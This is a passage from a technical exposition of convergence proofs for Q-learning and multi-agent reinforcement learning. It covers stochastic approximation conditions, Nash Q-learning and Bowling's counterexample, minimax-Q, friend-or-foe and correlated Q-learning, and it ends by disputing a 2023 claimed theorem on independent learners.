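F̄(s, a) = γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) [ max q(s′, b) − max q\*(s′, b) ].

Neither the maxima nor the averaging can enlarge a difference, as in the contraction argument for the Bellman operation, so the condition holds with κ = γ.

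For condition 4, q\* is constant, so it adds no variance to F(s, a), whose variance is at most twice the variance of the reward plus 2γ² times the square of the largest entry of q. That entry is at most max |q\*| + max |D|, so the variance grows no faster than the square of the largest error. The theorem then gives q → q\* with probability 1, which Watkins and Dayan had already proved by other means. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) still proves it this way.

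The five rounds of the earlier example illustrate the conditions. In rounds 1, 3 and 5, the samples that player 1 uses to update its entry for going have errors of −2, −1 and −0.5, half the meeting's errors of −4, −2 and −1 at the time. Player 1 never tries staying, so the entry for staying keeps its error of −1.5.

### What each condition prevents

Suppose the samples are perfect, so that F is always 0, and the step sizes are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on. An initial error of 4 falls to 3, then to about 2.67, then to 2.5. It approaches 2, half its starting value, because the product of (1 − 1/k²) from k = 2 onward is exactly 1/2. The step sizes add up to only about 0.64, so the table never reaches the target even with perfect samples.

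The condition on the squares rules out step sizes that shrink too slowly for the noise. Suppose the noise at the k-th visit is +√k or −√k with probability 1/(2k) each, and otherwise zero. Its variance is always 1. With steps of 1/√k, each nonzero noise term moves the entry by a full unit, and because the sum of 1/k is infinite, these moves never stop. With steps of 1/k, the moves are only 1/√k, which shrinks to zero.

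This condition is stricter than necessary when the rewards are bounded. Nguyen and colleagues prove that if the noise has a finite p-th moment (a finite average of its p-th power), steps proportional to k^(−ξ) suffice for 1/p < ξ ≤ 1. For p = 2 this range is the classical condition. They also prove that for smaller ξ, some noise with a finite p-th moment prevents convergence. Bounded noise has finite moments of every order, so steps of 1/√k or even k^(−0.1) are enough. However, their theorem applies when the whole table is updated at once with a common step size, so it does not directly cover a player who updates only the entry it has just visited.

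Condition 3 ensures that the expected updates move the estimates towards the target. If F̄ = D in every entry, each expected sample equals the current entry and nothing corrects the error. If F̄ = 1.5D, the error grows. The condition is sufficient but not necessary. If F̄ = −2D, the expected sample's error is twice the current one, which violates the condition, but the expected sample lies on the other side of the target, so small steps towards it still reduce the error. Showing that condition 3 fails therefore invalidates a proof that relies on it, but does not show that learning fails.

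Condition 4 keeps the noise from growing too fast as the error grows. Suppose F̄ is zero and the noise is +D² or −D² with equal probability, where D is the current error. If the error starts at 10 and the step sizes are 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4, the error is 55 or −45 after the first update, and its size is above 100,000 after the third, whatever the signs. Q-learning avoids this because each sample contains the next state's entry, not its square.

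The ceilings require a finite table. If a table had infinitely many entries and the player reached a new one each round, every entry could eventually be learned, but at any moment some unvisited entry would still have its initial error, so the largest error would never fall.

The player must also choose the entry and the step size before it sees the sample. If player 1 updated its entry for left only after receiving 4, and skipped the rounds in which it received 0, the entry would converge to 4, although the average reward is 3. Tsitsiklis makes this assumption explicit, as does *Convergence Results for Single-Step On-Policy Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms* (Singh, Jaakkola and colleagues, 2000). The choice of entry may still depend on anything that has happened before. Tsitsiklis notes that Watkins and Dayan's proof implicitly excluded such dependence, and so did not cover a player whose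 exploration responds to experience.

### A fixed target

Jaakkola and colleagues point out that one must know something about the optimal solution before applying the theorem. The learner itself does not need this knowledge. The proof begins by subtracting q\* from the table, so q\* must exist, stay the same in every round and satisfy an equation that makes condition 3 hold. For a single player, the Bellman equation provides all of this.

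In a game, each part can fail. When player 2 changes its policy, player 1's correct Q-values change too, so an error measured from the old values is no longer useful.

Condition 3 also rules out a second resting point, meaning another table at which every expected sample equals the current entry. F̄ and D are both measured from the target, so they would be equal at such a table, and the condition would require the largest error to be smaller than itself. The marginal equations have three solutions at the meeting. If the target is the one in which both players choose left, but the players' tables have settled at the one in which both choose right, player 1's entry for left is 0 instead of 4. Its expected sample is also 0, since player 2 is choosing right, so the expected update does not move the entry towards the target. Theorem 1 therefore cannot show on its own that marginal tables always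 converge in games with more than one equilibrium.

### Exploration that never stops

Condition 2 requires the player to visit every entry infinitely often, because each step size is at most 1 and finitely many of them have a finite sum. Infinitely many visits are not enough, however. Suppose the step size in round t is 1/t, whichever entry is updated, and one entry is updated only in rounds 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on. The player visits that entry infinitely often, but its step sizes sum to only about 1.64.

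The problem disappears if each entry has its own counter. Zhang (2025), in *Towards Formalizing Reinforcement Learning Theory*, notes that practitioners rarely use such counters. Without them, a proof must show separately that each entry's step sizes sum to infinity. They do if the player's action probabilities are fixed and every entry continues to be visited at a steady rate.

To use what it has learned, the player must also explore less over time. Singh and colleagues work out how quickly exploration may decrease. At the n-th visit to a state, the player chooses an action at random with probability c/n, where c is between 0 and 1, and otherwise takes the action with the highest entry. Because the sum of 1/n is infinite, the player tries every action infinitely often with probability 1, as long as every state remains reachable from every other. The proof uses a version of the Borel–Cantelli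 lemma that allows each choice to depend on earlier ones. If the probability of a random choice were 1/n², the sum would be finite and exploration would eventually stop.

The guarantee is weak in practice. With two actions and c = 0.5, a player whose preferred action stays the same tries the other one, on average, about 1.9 times in the first 1,000 visits and 3.6 times in the first million.

This exploration rate is high enough for a single player but can be too low for a joint table. Suppose both players use it, and consider the joint entry where each takes the action it does not currently prefer. Each player chooses that action with probability 0.25/n, so the pair comes up with probability 0.0625/n². These probabilities sum to about 0.1, so if the players' preferences do not change, the entry receives only finitely many updates, which violates condition 2. If the players instead explore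 with probability 0.5/√n, the pair comes up with probability 0.0625/n, and the sum is infinite.

### A bias that fades

Singh and colleagues weaken condition 3 to

size of F̄(x) ≤ κ max |D| + c,

where the extra bias c may vary from round to round but must go to zero with probability 1. The other conditions stay the same and so does the conclusion. The shrinking bounds explain why. Below a ceiling B, the errors are now pulled to at most κB + c, and once c is small compared with B, the next ceiling can still be lower. A bias that settles at a positive value c instead stops the descent at c/(1 − κ), which is 0.2 for a bias of 0.1 and κ = 0.5.

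Their application is SARSA, a variant of Q-learning whose sample uses the entry for the action the player takes next instead of the largest entry. Suppose player 1's entries at the meeting are 4 for left and 0 for right, and the player chooses at random 10 per cent of the time. It then takes left 95 per cent of the time, so the next entry averages 3.8 instead of 4. With γ = 0.5, the samples for going have a bias of −0.1. If the probability of choosing at random falls to zero, so does the bias.

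The bias fades only if the entries stay bounded, because otherwise the loss from an unlikely bad action could keep growing. Singh and colleagues prove that the entries stay bounded by comparing SARSA with two hypothetical Q-learners that follow the same sequence of updates, one using the largest entry in the next state and the other using the smallest. Both converge, and the SARSA table always lies between their tables.

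They also treat players who never stop exploring. If the player takes its highest-ranked action with one fixed probability, its second-ranked with another, and so on, SARSA converges to the correct values for a player who must behave this way. In the example, the target for going is 1.9 instead of 2. The proof works because an average with fixed weights on the ranked entries, like the maximum, never changes by more than the largest change in any table entry.

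That property can fail for Boltzmann exploration, a common smoothed best response that gives each action a probability proportional to the exponential of its value. With values 2 and 0, the average payoff is about 1.762. Raising the first value by 0.1 raises the average by about 0.109, or 0.104 after applying a discount factor of 0.95. The combined operation can therefore enlarge a difference instead of shrinking it, so condition 3 no longer follows.

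In a game, another player's learning disturbs the samples. An analyst may use the extension by treating the effect of player 2's changing policy as the bias c, but must then prove that c vanishes. Assuming that player 2's policy converges would assume part of what the theorem is meant to prove. If the target moves by an amount m in one round, the step size α does not multiply that movement, so the equivalent bias is m/α. With step sizes of 1/k, a target that moves by 1/k at each visit produces a constant bias of 1, even though the movements shrink to zero.

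### Other routes to convergence

Tsitsiklis's theorem covers much the same cases and a few more. It lets the learner use outdated copies of some entries, as happens when several processors share a table, provided that it eventually discards every old copy. A second version replaces the contraction condition with four others: the map has a unique fixed point, it is continuous, it is monotone (raising the entries of a table never lowers the result), and adding the same amount to every entry changes the result by at most that amount. This version handles single-player problems without discounting.

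Szepesvári and Littman's *A Unified Analysis of Value-Function-Based Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (1999) takes a more general approach. It proves convergence for a rule that updates one entry at a time by checking a simpler rule. Each update uses the table for both the old entry and the value of the next state. The simpler rule takes the next state's value from the correct table in every round, so the samples have a fixed mean and learning reduces to averaging. If the simpler rule converges to the correct table, the original rule does too, provided that two bounds hold. Changing the old entry by one unit may change the new entry by at most g, and changing the next-state values by up to one unit may change it by at most h, with h ≤ γ(1 − g). The product of the g's over time must also go to zero.

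For Q-learning g = 1 − α and h = γα, so the last two requirements hold if the step sizes sum to infinity. *The Convergence of a General Value Iteration Process* states a version of the theorem that allows infinitely many entries if the averaging converges uniformly. The approach also covers Q-learning for some stochastic games, because the maximum can be replaced with another value, such as the zero-sum value, if the replacement never magnifies differences between tables. The main issue for Nash Q-learning is whether the Nash value meets this condition in a general-sum game.

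The differential-equation method does not need a contraction. When the step sizes are small, many updates happen before the table changes much, so the noise averages out and the table approximately follows the solution of a differential equation that contains only the expected update. For a single entry with a mean reward of 3, the equation is dq/dt = 3 − q, and every solution approaches 3. Time in the equation is the sum of the step sizes so far, so 1,000 visits with steps of 1/k amount to about 7.5 units of time, and the sum must be infinite for time to increase without limit. If every solution approaches the same point and the table stays bounded, the table converges to that point. Any proof that the solutions approach that point is enough, which is useful in games, where contractions are rare. However, Tsitsiklis notes that the method would require the player to visit each entry with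 a well-defined long-run frequency. Zhang also warns that such proofs are error-prone, citing a peer-reviewed result that its authors later found to be wrong and a gap in the first edition of a standard textbook.

### How fast, and how certain

Convergence with probability 1 may be very slow. Suppose there is no noise, the player updates every entry in every round, the step size in round k is 1/k, and each sample's error is γ times the current estimate's error. Each update then multiplies the error by 1 − (1 − γ)/k, so after k rounds the error is roughly proportional to k^(−(1 − γ)). With γ = 0.9 this is k^(−0.1), so halving the error takes about 1,000 times as many rounds.

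Step sizes that shrink more slowly give better convergence rates. In *Almost Sure Convergence Rates of Stochastic Approximation and Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Xie and Zhang (2026) prove that with steps proportional to n^(−η) in round n, for η between 1/2 and 1, the squared error eventually falls faster than n^(−ζ) for every ζ below 2η − 1, whatever the contraction factor. With η = 0.8, the error falls almost as fast as n^(−0.3), and halving it takes about ten times as many rounds. The best earlier result for this setting, by Qian and colleagues in 2024, gave a rate of only about n^(−0.1) for the error. These rates hold only in the long run and do not determine how many rounds a particular game needs.

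For steps of exactly 1/(n + 1), Liu and colleagues' exponent for the squared error is at most 2(1 − κ) when that is below 1. This limit agrees with the calculation above if the player updates every entry in every round. If the player updates only one of 350 equally frequent entries per round, the average update has a contraction factor of 1 − (1 − γ)/350, and with γ = 0.9 the exponent falls to about 0.0006. Steps that depend on the total number of rounds are then useless unless they shrink more slowly than 1/n or start from a much larger multiple of 1/n.

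Zhang has also produced the first computer-checked proof that Q-learning converges, written in the proof assistant Lean. It replaces the largest error with a smooth substitute, the p-th root of the sum of the errors' p-th powers. For p = 2 this is the Euclidean distance, which fails in the example with ten entries, but as p grows the substitute approaches the largest error. With 350 entries and a contraction factor of 0.9, p = 56 is large enough. The proof then applies a 1971 theorem of Robbins and Siegmund instead of the theorem of Jaakkola, Jordan and Singh. The classical theory relied on the same kind of smooth-distance argument.

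The computer-checked theorem assumes step sizes of 1/(t + 2)^ν with ν between 2/3 and 1, and a player that chooses its actions with fixed probabilities. Liu and colleagues also assume that one unchanging random process generates the data. This assumption fails when both players adjust their policies as they learn. Zhang expects that extending the computer-checked proof even to a single player with a changing policy would require major changes.

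## Nash Q-learning when both players see everything

When both players keep Q-tables over joint actions, the value assigned to the next state is the only part of a sample that changes as they learn. Nash Q-learning takes that value from an equilibrium of the stage game that the current tables define at the next state, so a convergence proof has to bound how much the equilibrium payoff can change when the tables change slightly.

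In *Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, Hu and Wellman (1998) introduced Nash Q-learning and gave a proof that it reaches a Nash equilibrium under certain conditions. In *Convergence Problems of General-Sum Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, Bowling (2000) gave a counterexample to a lemma that the proof depends on and proposed stronger conditions. The theorem in Hu and Wellman's 2003 paper uses these stronger conditions.

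### The algorithm in steps

Both players start from the same pair of tables, for example all zeros, and repeat four steps:

1. In state s, each player chooses an action, usually its part of an equilibrium of the current stage game, and sometimes a random one.
2. Both players observe the joint action (a1, a2), both rewards and the next state s′.
3. Each player finds a Nash equilibrium of the stage game formed by Q1 and Q2 in s′. Call the two payoffs at that equilibrium N1(s′) and N2(s′).
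4. Each player updates one entry in each table:

new Qi(s, a1, a2) = old Qi(s, a1, a2) + α [ ri + γ Ni(s′) − old Qi(s, a1, a2) ].

The random choices in step 1 keep every joint entry updated, as the step-size conditions require. Medhin and colleagues describe a version without random choices in step 1, in which the players always draw their actions from the current equilibrium. If that equilibrium is pure and stays the same, the players take only one joint action in each state.

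In the example game with the start and the meeting, take γ = 0.5 and α = 0.5. Suppose both players go and then both choose left. The first round raises player 2's entry for both going from 0 to 0.5 and leaves player 1's at 0. The second round raises the meeting's entries for both choosing left to 2 for player 1 and 1 for player 2. The meeting's other entries are still 0. If both players now go again, they need the meeting's Nash values. Both choosing left is an equilibrium worth 2 to player 1 and 1 to player 2. Both choosing right is also an equilibrium, worth 0 to each, because a player who switches to left alone still gets 0. The entries for both going become 0.5 and 1 if the players use the first equilibrium, and 0 and 0.75 if they use the second. The players therefore have to select an equilibrium almost from the beginning, when most of their table entries are still guesses.

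### Finding an equilibrium of the stage game

Step 3 requires a method for solving one-round games. The Lemke–Howson algorithm uses the fact that a pair of policies is an equilibrium exactly when every action of each player is unused or a best reply to the other player's policy. The algorithm gives the actions weights and keeps every action's payoff against the other player's weights at 1 or below. An action counts as a best reply when its payoff reaches 1. The algorithm converts the weights to probabilities only at the end.

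All weights are zero at first, so every action passes the test as unused. The algorithm then picks one action, exempts it from the test, and raises its weight until some action of the other player reaches a payoff of 1. If that action is unused, it is now also a best reply, so the algorithm can safely raise its weight. It continues in this way, alternating between the players, until the exempted action passes the test again.

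At the meeting, suppose the algorithm starts by raising the weight of player 1's left. Player 2's left earns 2 per unit of that weight, so its payoff reaches 1 when the weight is 1/2. The algorithm then raises the weight of player 2's left. Player 1's left earns 4 per unit of that weight, so its payoff reaches 1 when the weight is 1/4. Both players' left choices are now best replies, and their right choices are unused. Rescaling the weights to probabilities gives the equilibrium in which both choose left. If the algorithm starts with either player's right instead, it ends with both choosing right. It never reaches the mixed equilibrium from this starting point.

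The choice of starting action therefore implicitly selects an equilibrium. If player 1's program starts with left and player 2's with right, player 1 records the meeting as worth 4 and 2, while player 2 records it as worth 2 and 4. From then on their copies of the tables disagree, even though both players have seen the same rounds.

Ties cause a different problem. If two actions reach a payoff of 1 at the same moment, the next move is ambiguous, and a program that doesn't handle ties may loop forever or stop with an error. The usual remedy is a rule that breaks ties as if the payoffs had been changed by tiny, unequal amounts. Tables that start at zero consist entirely of ties, so a program needs such a rule from the first round.

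Ozdaglar and colleagues remark that update rules with this much coordination and computation resemble methods for computing an equilibrium more than the natural behaviour of self-interested players. The convergence theorem still holds, but this limits what it can explain about real competitors, who have no reason to run the same solver with the same starting action.

### Why the Nash value can jump

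Suppose that in some state player 1 can choose Up or Down, while player 2 has only one action. Up gives player 1 a payoff of d and player 2 a payoff of 10. Down gives both of them 0.

If d = 0.01, player 1 chooses Up and player 2's Nash value is 10. If d = −0.01, player 1 chooses Down and player 2's Nash value is 0. The two pairs of tables differ only in one of player 1's entries, by 0.02, yet player 2's Nash value changes by 10. If another state always leads to this one and γ = 0.9, a single backup turns a difference of 0.02 into a difference of 9, which is 450 times as large. Halving d doubles this factor, so no constant bounds it, let alone one below 1.

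Single-player Q-learning has no such jumps. A lone player also switches actions when d passes through zero, but the two actions have equal payoffs at that point, so the maximum changes continuously. In a game, the player who switches is also indifferent at that point, but the switch may greatly change the other player's payoff.

A rule for selecting equilibria does not help here, because the stage game has exactly one equilibrium when d = 0.01 and exactly one when d = −0.01.

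### Two conditions that restore the contraction

Hu and Wellman's proof works for stage games with either of two special kinds of equilibrium.

A *global optimum* is a pair of policies that gives each player the highest payoff that player could get from any pair of policies. If both players receive 10 for meeting on the left, 1 for meeting on the right and 0 otherwise, both choosing left is a global optimum.

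A *saddle point* is a Nash equilibrium in which neither player is worse off if the other deviates. Mutual defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma is an example. Each player receives −3, and if one switches to cooperating, the other's payoff rises to 0.

The proof needs the same inequality in both cases. Let A and B be two versions of player 1's joint entries at one state, differing by at most δ. The claim is that player 1's Nash value changes by at most δ. The argument for player 2 is the same with the roles exchanged.

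Suppose first that both versions of the stage game have a global optimum and that the players use it. Player 1's Nash value is then the largest entry in its table, because a global optimum gives player 1 its highest possible payoff and no mixture of entries can exceed the largest one. The largest entries of A and B differ by at most δ, as in the contraction argument for one player.

Now suppose that both versions have a saddle point. Write A(x, y) for player 1's expected payoff under A when player 1 uses the probabilities x and player 2 uses y. Let (x, y) be a saddle point of the game with table A and (u, w) a saddle point of the game with table B. Then

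A(x, y) ≤ A(x, w) ≤ B(x, w) + δ ≤ B(u, w) + δ.

The first inequality holds because (x, y) is a saddle point, so player 1's payoff does not fall when player 2 switches from y to w. The second holds because corresponding entries differ by at most δ, so their averages under the same strategies do too. The third holds because u is a best reply to w under B. The Nash value under A is therefore at most δ above the Nash value under B, and swapping the two games gives the bound in the other direction.

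Given this inequality, the rest of the proof follows the single-player case. It measures the errors from the tables of an equilibrium whose stage games satisfy the same condition. Condition 3 of the theorem of Jaakkola, Jordan and Singh then holds with κ = γ.

Setting A = B and δ = 0 in the chain shows that all saddle points of a stage game give the same payoffs. All global optima do too. A stage game may still have other equilibria, such as both players choosing right in the game with payoffs of 10 and 1. If the players sometimes used that one, the Nash value would drop from 10 to 1 without any change in the tables. The proof must therefore assume either that the players always use the special equilibrium or that no other exists. *Multiagent Learning in the Presence of Agents with Limitations* (Bowling, 2003) states the conditions in the stricter form, with a single equilibrium in every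 stage game.

### Bowling's counterexample

Under the 1998 lemma, each stage game could satisfy either condition, so the two tables in a comparison could satisfy different ones. The argument above does not cover that case.

Bowling's counterexample is a game with three states in a row. In the first state, both players receive 0 and the game moves to the middle state. There each player chooses A or B and receives a reward, and the game moves to an end state worth 0. The game has a small parameter e, set here to 0.1, and a discount factor of 0.9. The table below compares the correct Q-values with an altered version, with player 1's value first in each pair.

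| | Correct tables | Altered tables |
|---|---|---|
| Middle state: both choose A | 1, 1 | 1.1, 1.1 |
| Middle state: player 1 A, player 2 B | 0.8, 1.1 | 0.9, 1 |
| Middle state: player 1 B, player 2 A | 1.1, 0.8 | 1, 0.9 |
| Middle state: both choose B | 0.9, 0.9 | 0.8, 0.8 |
| Only equilibrium of the middle state | Both B | Both A |
| Nash values of the middle state | 0.9, 0.9 | 1.1, 1.1 |
| Opening state, before the backup | 0.81, 0.81 | 0.9, 0.9 |
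| Opening state, after the backup | 0.81, 0.81 | 0.99, 0.99 |

Every entry of the middle state differs by 0.1 between the two tables, and the opening state differs by 0.09, so the tables are 0.1 apart. After one backup, the middle state is correct in both tables because its entries are the rewards. The opening state becomes 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 in one table and 0.9 × 1.1 = 0.99 in the other. The tables are now 0.18 apart, but a contraction would have brought them within 0.09 of each other. In general, a distance of e becomes 2γe, so the backup increases the distance whenever γ is above 0.5.

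In the correct tables, both players choosing B is a saddle point. If either switches to A, the other's payoff rises from 0.9 to 1.1. Both choosing B is not a global optimum, since both would receive more if both chose A. In the altered tables, both choosing A is a global optimum but not a saddle point, because a player's payoff falls from 1.1 to 0.9 if the other deviates. Changing each entry by 0.1 moves the equilibrium to a different pair of actions and changes its value by 0.2.

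Each stage game here has only one equilibrium, so, as Bowling points out, multiple equilibria cannot be the only reason convergence is difficult. The example refutes a general statement about pairs of tables. It also violates condition 3, which compares the current tables only with the target, because one of the example's two versions is the correct one.

Nash Q-learning nevertheless converges in this game. Every sample for the middle state equals the correct reward, so each visit shrinks the error of the entry it updates, and the step sizes are large enough in total to drive that error to zero. In the correct tables, B is better than A by 0.1 for each player, whatever the other does. Once all errors are below 0.05, B is still better in the estimated game, so the players find the right equilibrium and its estimated value is off by less than 0.05. The samples for the opening state then approach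 0.81, and so does its entry. Exact backups are faster, because the second backup changes the entry from 0.99 to 0.81.

The counterexample therefore refutes the lemma but leaves open whether the algorithm converges. The same reasoning covers the meeting in the running example, where none of the three equilibria is a global optimum or a saddle point. The meeting's entries depend only on rewards, so they settle first. If the players consistently select the equilibrium in which both choose left, small errors do not disturb it, and the start's entries settle afterwards. This backwards argument works because play never returns to the meeting from the end of the game. In a game that keeps returning to the same states, an error in one stage game can affect the values of others and, through them, its own values, so the proof needs something like the contraction.

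### Why nobody can check the condition in advance

Bowling's repaired assumption is that every stage game that arises during learning has a global optimum, or that every one has a saddle point. It applies to the estimated tables in every round as well as the correct ones. The estimates depend on the starting values, the random rewards and transitions, and the order in which the players try their actions. In his 2003 thesis, Bowling calls the assumption a serious restriction because one cannot predict whether it will continue to hold during learning.

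Replacing the meeting game with a Prisoner's Dilemma shows how little the correct tables determine about the estimates. The correct stage game has a saddle point, where both players defect, but no global optimum. If the estimates start at zero with α = 0.5, both players defect on the first visit, and only player 1 cooperates on the second, the estimated stage game is then as follows.

| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
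|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 cooperates** | 0, 0 | −2.5, 0 |
| **Player 1 defects** | 0, 0 | −1.5, −1.5 |

Mutual cooperation is now a global optimum, because 0 is the largest entry in each player's table. The game has no saddle point, because in every equilibrium player 2 cooperates and both players receive 0, but player 1 would receive less if player 2 defected. The run has passed through a stage game with only a global optimum on its way to one with only a saddle point, so the repaired theorem does not apply to it. Whether the assumption has held so far depends on the order of play. If the two outcomes with a lone defector come first, followed by mutual defection and then mutual cooperation, the first four estimated games all have a saddle point.

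The condition is certain to hold in two cases. If the players have identical rewards and start from identical tables, the tables stay identical, and the joint action with the largest entry is always a global optimum. If their rewards and starting tables are exactly opposed, every stage game is zero-sum and has a saddle point. General-sum games are supposed to go beyond these two extreme classes. Medhin and colleagues likewise describe the conditions as difficult to ensure.

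The stage games in Hu and Wellman's grid-game experiments violated the condition, but learning still converged every time in one game and sometimes in the other.

### Minimax-Q

One can also change the backup so that it contracts for every possible table, with no condition on the stage games. Littman (1994), in *Markov Games as a Framework for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, did this for zero-sum games before Nash Q-learning existed. In minimax-Q, player 1 values the next state at the highest average payoff it can guarantee there, whatever player 2 does:

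V1(s′) = max over x of min over a2 of Σ x(a1) Q1(s′, a1, a2),

where x ranges over player 1's possible probabilities and the sum runs over player 1's actions. A linear program finds this value: choose x and a number v to make v as large as possible, subject to the condition that x earns at least v against each action of player 2. Linear programs are much easier to solve than general two-player games.

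This is Shapley's zero-sum value. The backup is therefore a contraction for every table, because averaging, minimizing and maximizing cannot enlarge a difference. Littman published the algorithm, minimax-Q, before he had the proof. In ML Retrospectives' *A Retrospective for "Markov games that people play"*, he recalls that Csaba Szepesvári helped work out convergence conditions, which minimax-Q turned out to satisfy and which also helped prove convergence for several other learning rules.

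In a zero-sum game, the limit is the equilibrium value. As Bowling notes, player 2 only has to keep trying all its actions. It need not learn in the same way as player 1, or even settle on a policy. Because the limit does not depend on player 2's policy, player 1 does not learn to exploit a weak opponent. Bowling's example is rock-paper-scissors against someone who almost always plays rock. Paper would win nearly every round, but minimax-Q still converges to playing each action a third of the time, which wins as often as it loses.

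Player 1 computes its minimax value from its own table alone, so it needs to see player 2's actions but not player 2's rewards. Either player can therefore run minimax-Q in any general-sum game, and its table will still converge. The limit is the value of a fictitious zero-sum game in which the other player's only aim is to minimize the learner's payoff. The limiting policy guarantees the learner that value against any opponent, but two such policies together need not be an equilibrium.

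At the meeting, player 1 guarantees itself 4/3 by choosing left with probability 1/3, since it then expects 1/3 × 4 if player 2 chooses left and 2/3 × 2 if player 2 chooses right. Player 2 guarantees itself 4/3 by choosing left with probability 2/3. Against the other's policy, either player could double its expected payoff to 2/3 × 4 = 8/3, player 1 by always choosing left and player 2 by always choosing right. At the start, a player who plans on the guarantee expects at most 0.5 × 4/3 = 2/3 from going, so player 1 stays and receives 1.5, while player 2 goes and receives 1. By changing only its own policy, neither player can gain from the start, but either could gain if play reached the meeting. The pair is therefore not a Nash equilibrium in the sense used here, which requires that no player can gain from any state.

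### Friend-or-foe Q-learning

Under either of Hu and Wellman's two conditions, player 1 can compute its Nash value from its own table alone, without solving for an equilibrium. At a global optimum, this value is the largest entry in the table. At a saddle point, it is player 1's minimax value. Player 1's saddle-point policy guarantees at least the Nash value, because player 2 cannot reduce player 1's payoff by deviating. Player 1 cannot guarantee more, because player 2's equilibrium policy limits player 1's payoff to the Nash value.

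*Friend-or-Foe Q-Learning in General-Sum Games* (Littman, 2001) defines an algorithm from these two values. Each player classifies the other as a friend or a foe, because it has been told or has inferred this from the observed rewards. Against a foe, it runs minimax-Q. With a friend, it uses its largest Q-value over all joint actions, as if the friend would choose the action that is best for the learner. Both backups are contractions over all Q-tables, so friend-or-foe Q-learning converges in every finite game, whatever stage games arise during learning.

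Nash Q-learning makes the same updates as friend-Q when Hu and Wellman's global-optimum condition holds throughout, and the same updates as foe-Q when their saddle-point condition holds throughout. The second table and the Lemke–Howson algorithm therefore affect the learned values only in games that the theorem does not cover.

The friend and foe values also bound the equilibrium values. In any stage game, a player's Nash value is at least its minimax value, because otherwise the player could gain by switching to the policy that guarantees the minimax value. It is also at most the largest entry in the player's payoff table. Raising the entries of a table never lowers the friend or foe backup, so repeating the backups preserves this ordering. Every stationary equilibrium therefore gives a player a value between its foe value and its friend value in every state. In the example, player 1's foe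 value at the start is 1.5 and its friend value is 2, and its values in the three equilibria are 2, 1.5 and 1.5. Player 2's foe and friend values are 1 and 3, and its equilibrium values are 2, 1 and 1. These bounds provide a quick check on any claim that a learning method has found an equilibrium, although values inside the bounds do not prove the claim.

Outside its own class of games, friend-Q can converge to values that the players never receive. In the meeting example, it gives each player a value of 4, but each plans on its own maximum and they miss each other. In a Prisoner's Dilemma repeated forever with γ = 0.5, friend-Q gives each player a value of 0, because each player's best outcome is to defect while the other cooperates. Both players then defect in every round and receive −3/(1 − 0.5) = −6. Their policies are an equilibrium, but the values in their tables are too high by 6.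 So even when a table converges, its policies may not form an equilibrium, and its values may not be what the players will get.

Friend-Q can also fail to coordinate in games it was designed for. Suppose both players receive 1 if they choose the same action, left or right, and 0 otherwise. The friend tables converge to the correct values, but they contain two equally good joint actions, so one player may choose left while the other chooses right. Saddle points do not have this problem. If (x, y) and (u, w) are both saddle points of a stage game, so is (x, w), and the players can pick different ones and still play a saddle point. For identical-interest games, Bowling mentions two methods with stronger guarantees. Wang and Sandholm's Optimal Adaptive Learning always converges to the best equilibrium when both players use it, and a method by Brafman and Tennenholtz reaches one in polynomial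 time with high probability.

*Actor-Dual-Critic Dynamics for Zero-sum and Identical-Interest Stochastic Games* (2026) notes that identical-interest games may have equilibria with different values, and that value iteration may not contract in them. This does not contradict the result for friend-Q, because friend-Q always plans on the best joint action, while the difficulty arises for players who respond to each other and settle on whichever equilibrium they reach first. In the game with payoffs of 10 and 1, once both players have settled on the right, neither has a reason to switch alone, so the value of that state depends on their history as well as the rewards.

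### Correlated Q-learning

Greenwald and Hall proposed another replacement for the Nash value in 2002. They used correlated equilibria, in which the players may coordinate their random choices through a shared signal. A mediator, or a source of randomness that both players can observe, draws a joint action from a known distribution π(a1, a2) and tells each player its own part. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if neither player can gain by departing from what it hears. For player 1 this means that, for every recommended action a and every alternative b,

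Σ π(a, a2) [ Q1(s, a, a2) − Q1(s, b, a2) ] ≥ 0,

where the sum runs over player 2's actions. Player 2 has conditions of the same form. Every Nash equilibrium satisfies them, with the players' choices independent.

At the meeting, the players can toss a coin and both choose left on heads and both right on tails. Each then has an expected payoff of 3, compared with 4/3 in the mixed Nash equilibrium. A player who sees heads knows that the other has seen it too and will choose left, so choosing right would yield 0.

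The incentive conditions for a correlated equilibrium are linear in the joint-action probabilities, so a linear program can find such an equilibrium even in a general-sum game. In the random test game with 5 and 7 actions, the program has 35 probabilities and 20 + 42 = 62 incentive conditions per state. Solving it avoids the general-sum Nash equilibrium computation that Nash Q-learning needs in each round. But the players still need a rule for selecting one of the many correlated equilibria, and they need the shared signal during both learning and play.

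The linear program does not restore the contraction. In the Up and Down example, player 2 has only one action, so the only correlated equilibrium is for player 1 to take its better action. Player 2's value still jumps from 10 to 0 when d changes sign.

The running example contains a similar jump. Suppose the players select the correlated equilibrium that maximizes the smaller of their two payoffs. At the meeting this is the coin toss, worth 3 to each. Going is then worth 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 to player 1, the same as staying. If player 1's entry for both choosing left is 3.99 instead of 4, going is worth slightly less than 1.5, player 1 stays, and player 2's value at the start is 1. If the entry is 4.01, player 1 goes, and player 2's value is about 2.5. An error of 0.01 in either direction therefore determines player 2's value at the start, and the difference would carry over to any state that leads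 there.

Greenwald and Hall supported correlated-Q with experiments, but no one has proved that it converges in all general-sum games. In zero-sum games, every correlated equilibrium gives the players their minimax payoffs, so correlated-Q makes the same updates as minimax-Q and converges for the same reason.

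## Q-learning without seeing the opponent's actions: a 2023 proof checked

Minimax-Q and friend-or-foe Q-learning converge in every finite game, but a player must see the other's actions to use them, and the limit need not be an equilibrium. Medhin, Papanicolaou and Zrida claimed in their Theorem 3.1 that players who don't see each other's actions reach a Nash equilibrium in every finite two-player stochastic game if each runs ordinary Q-learning on its own marginal table.

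The theorem is false as stated. Both lemmas the proof relies on contain an error, and in matching pennies the rule can cycle forever even when all of the theorem's assumptions hold.

### The learning rule and the claim

In each round, each player i draws an action a from a policy that is greedy for its marginal table qi, receives its own reward ri and observes the next state s′. It then applies the single-player Q-learning update to the entry it used:

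new qi(s, a) = old qi(s, a) + α [ ri + γ max qi(s′, b) − old qi(s, a) ].

Each player therefore treats the other as part of the environment.

The rule is appealing because the players don't compute an equilibrium at any step. They therefore avoid the Lemke–Howson algorithm, which can fail on ties, and they don't have to agree in advance on which equilibrium to use.

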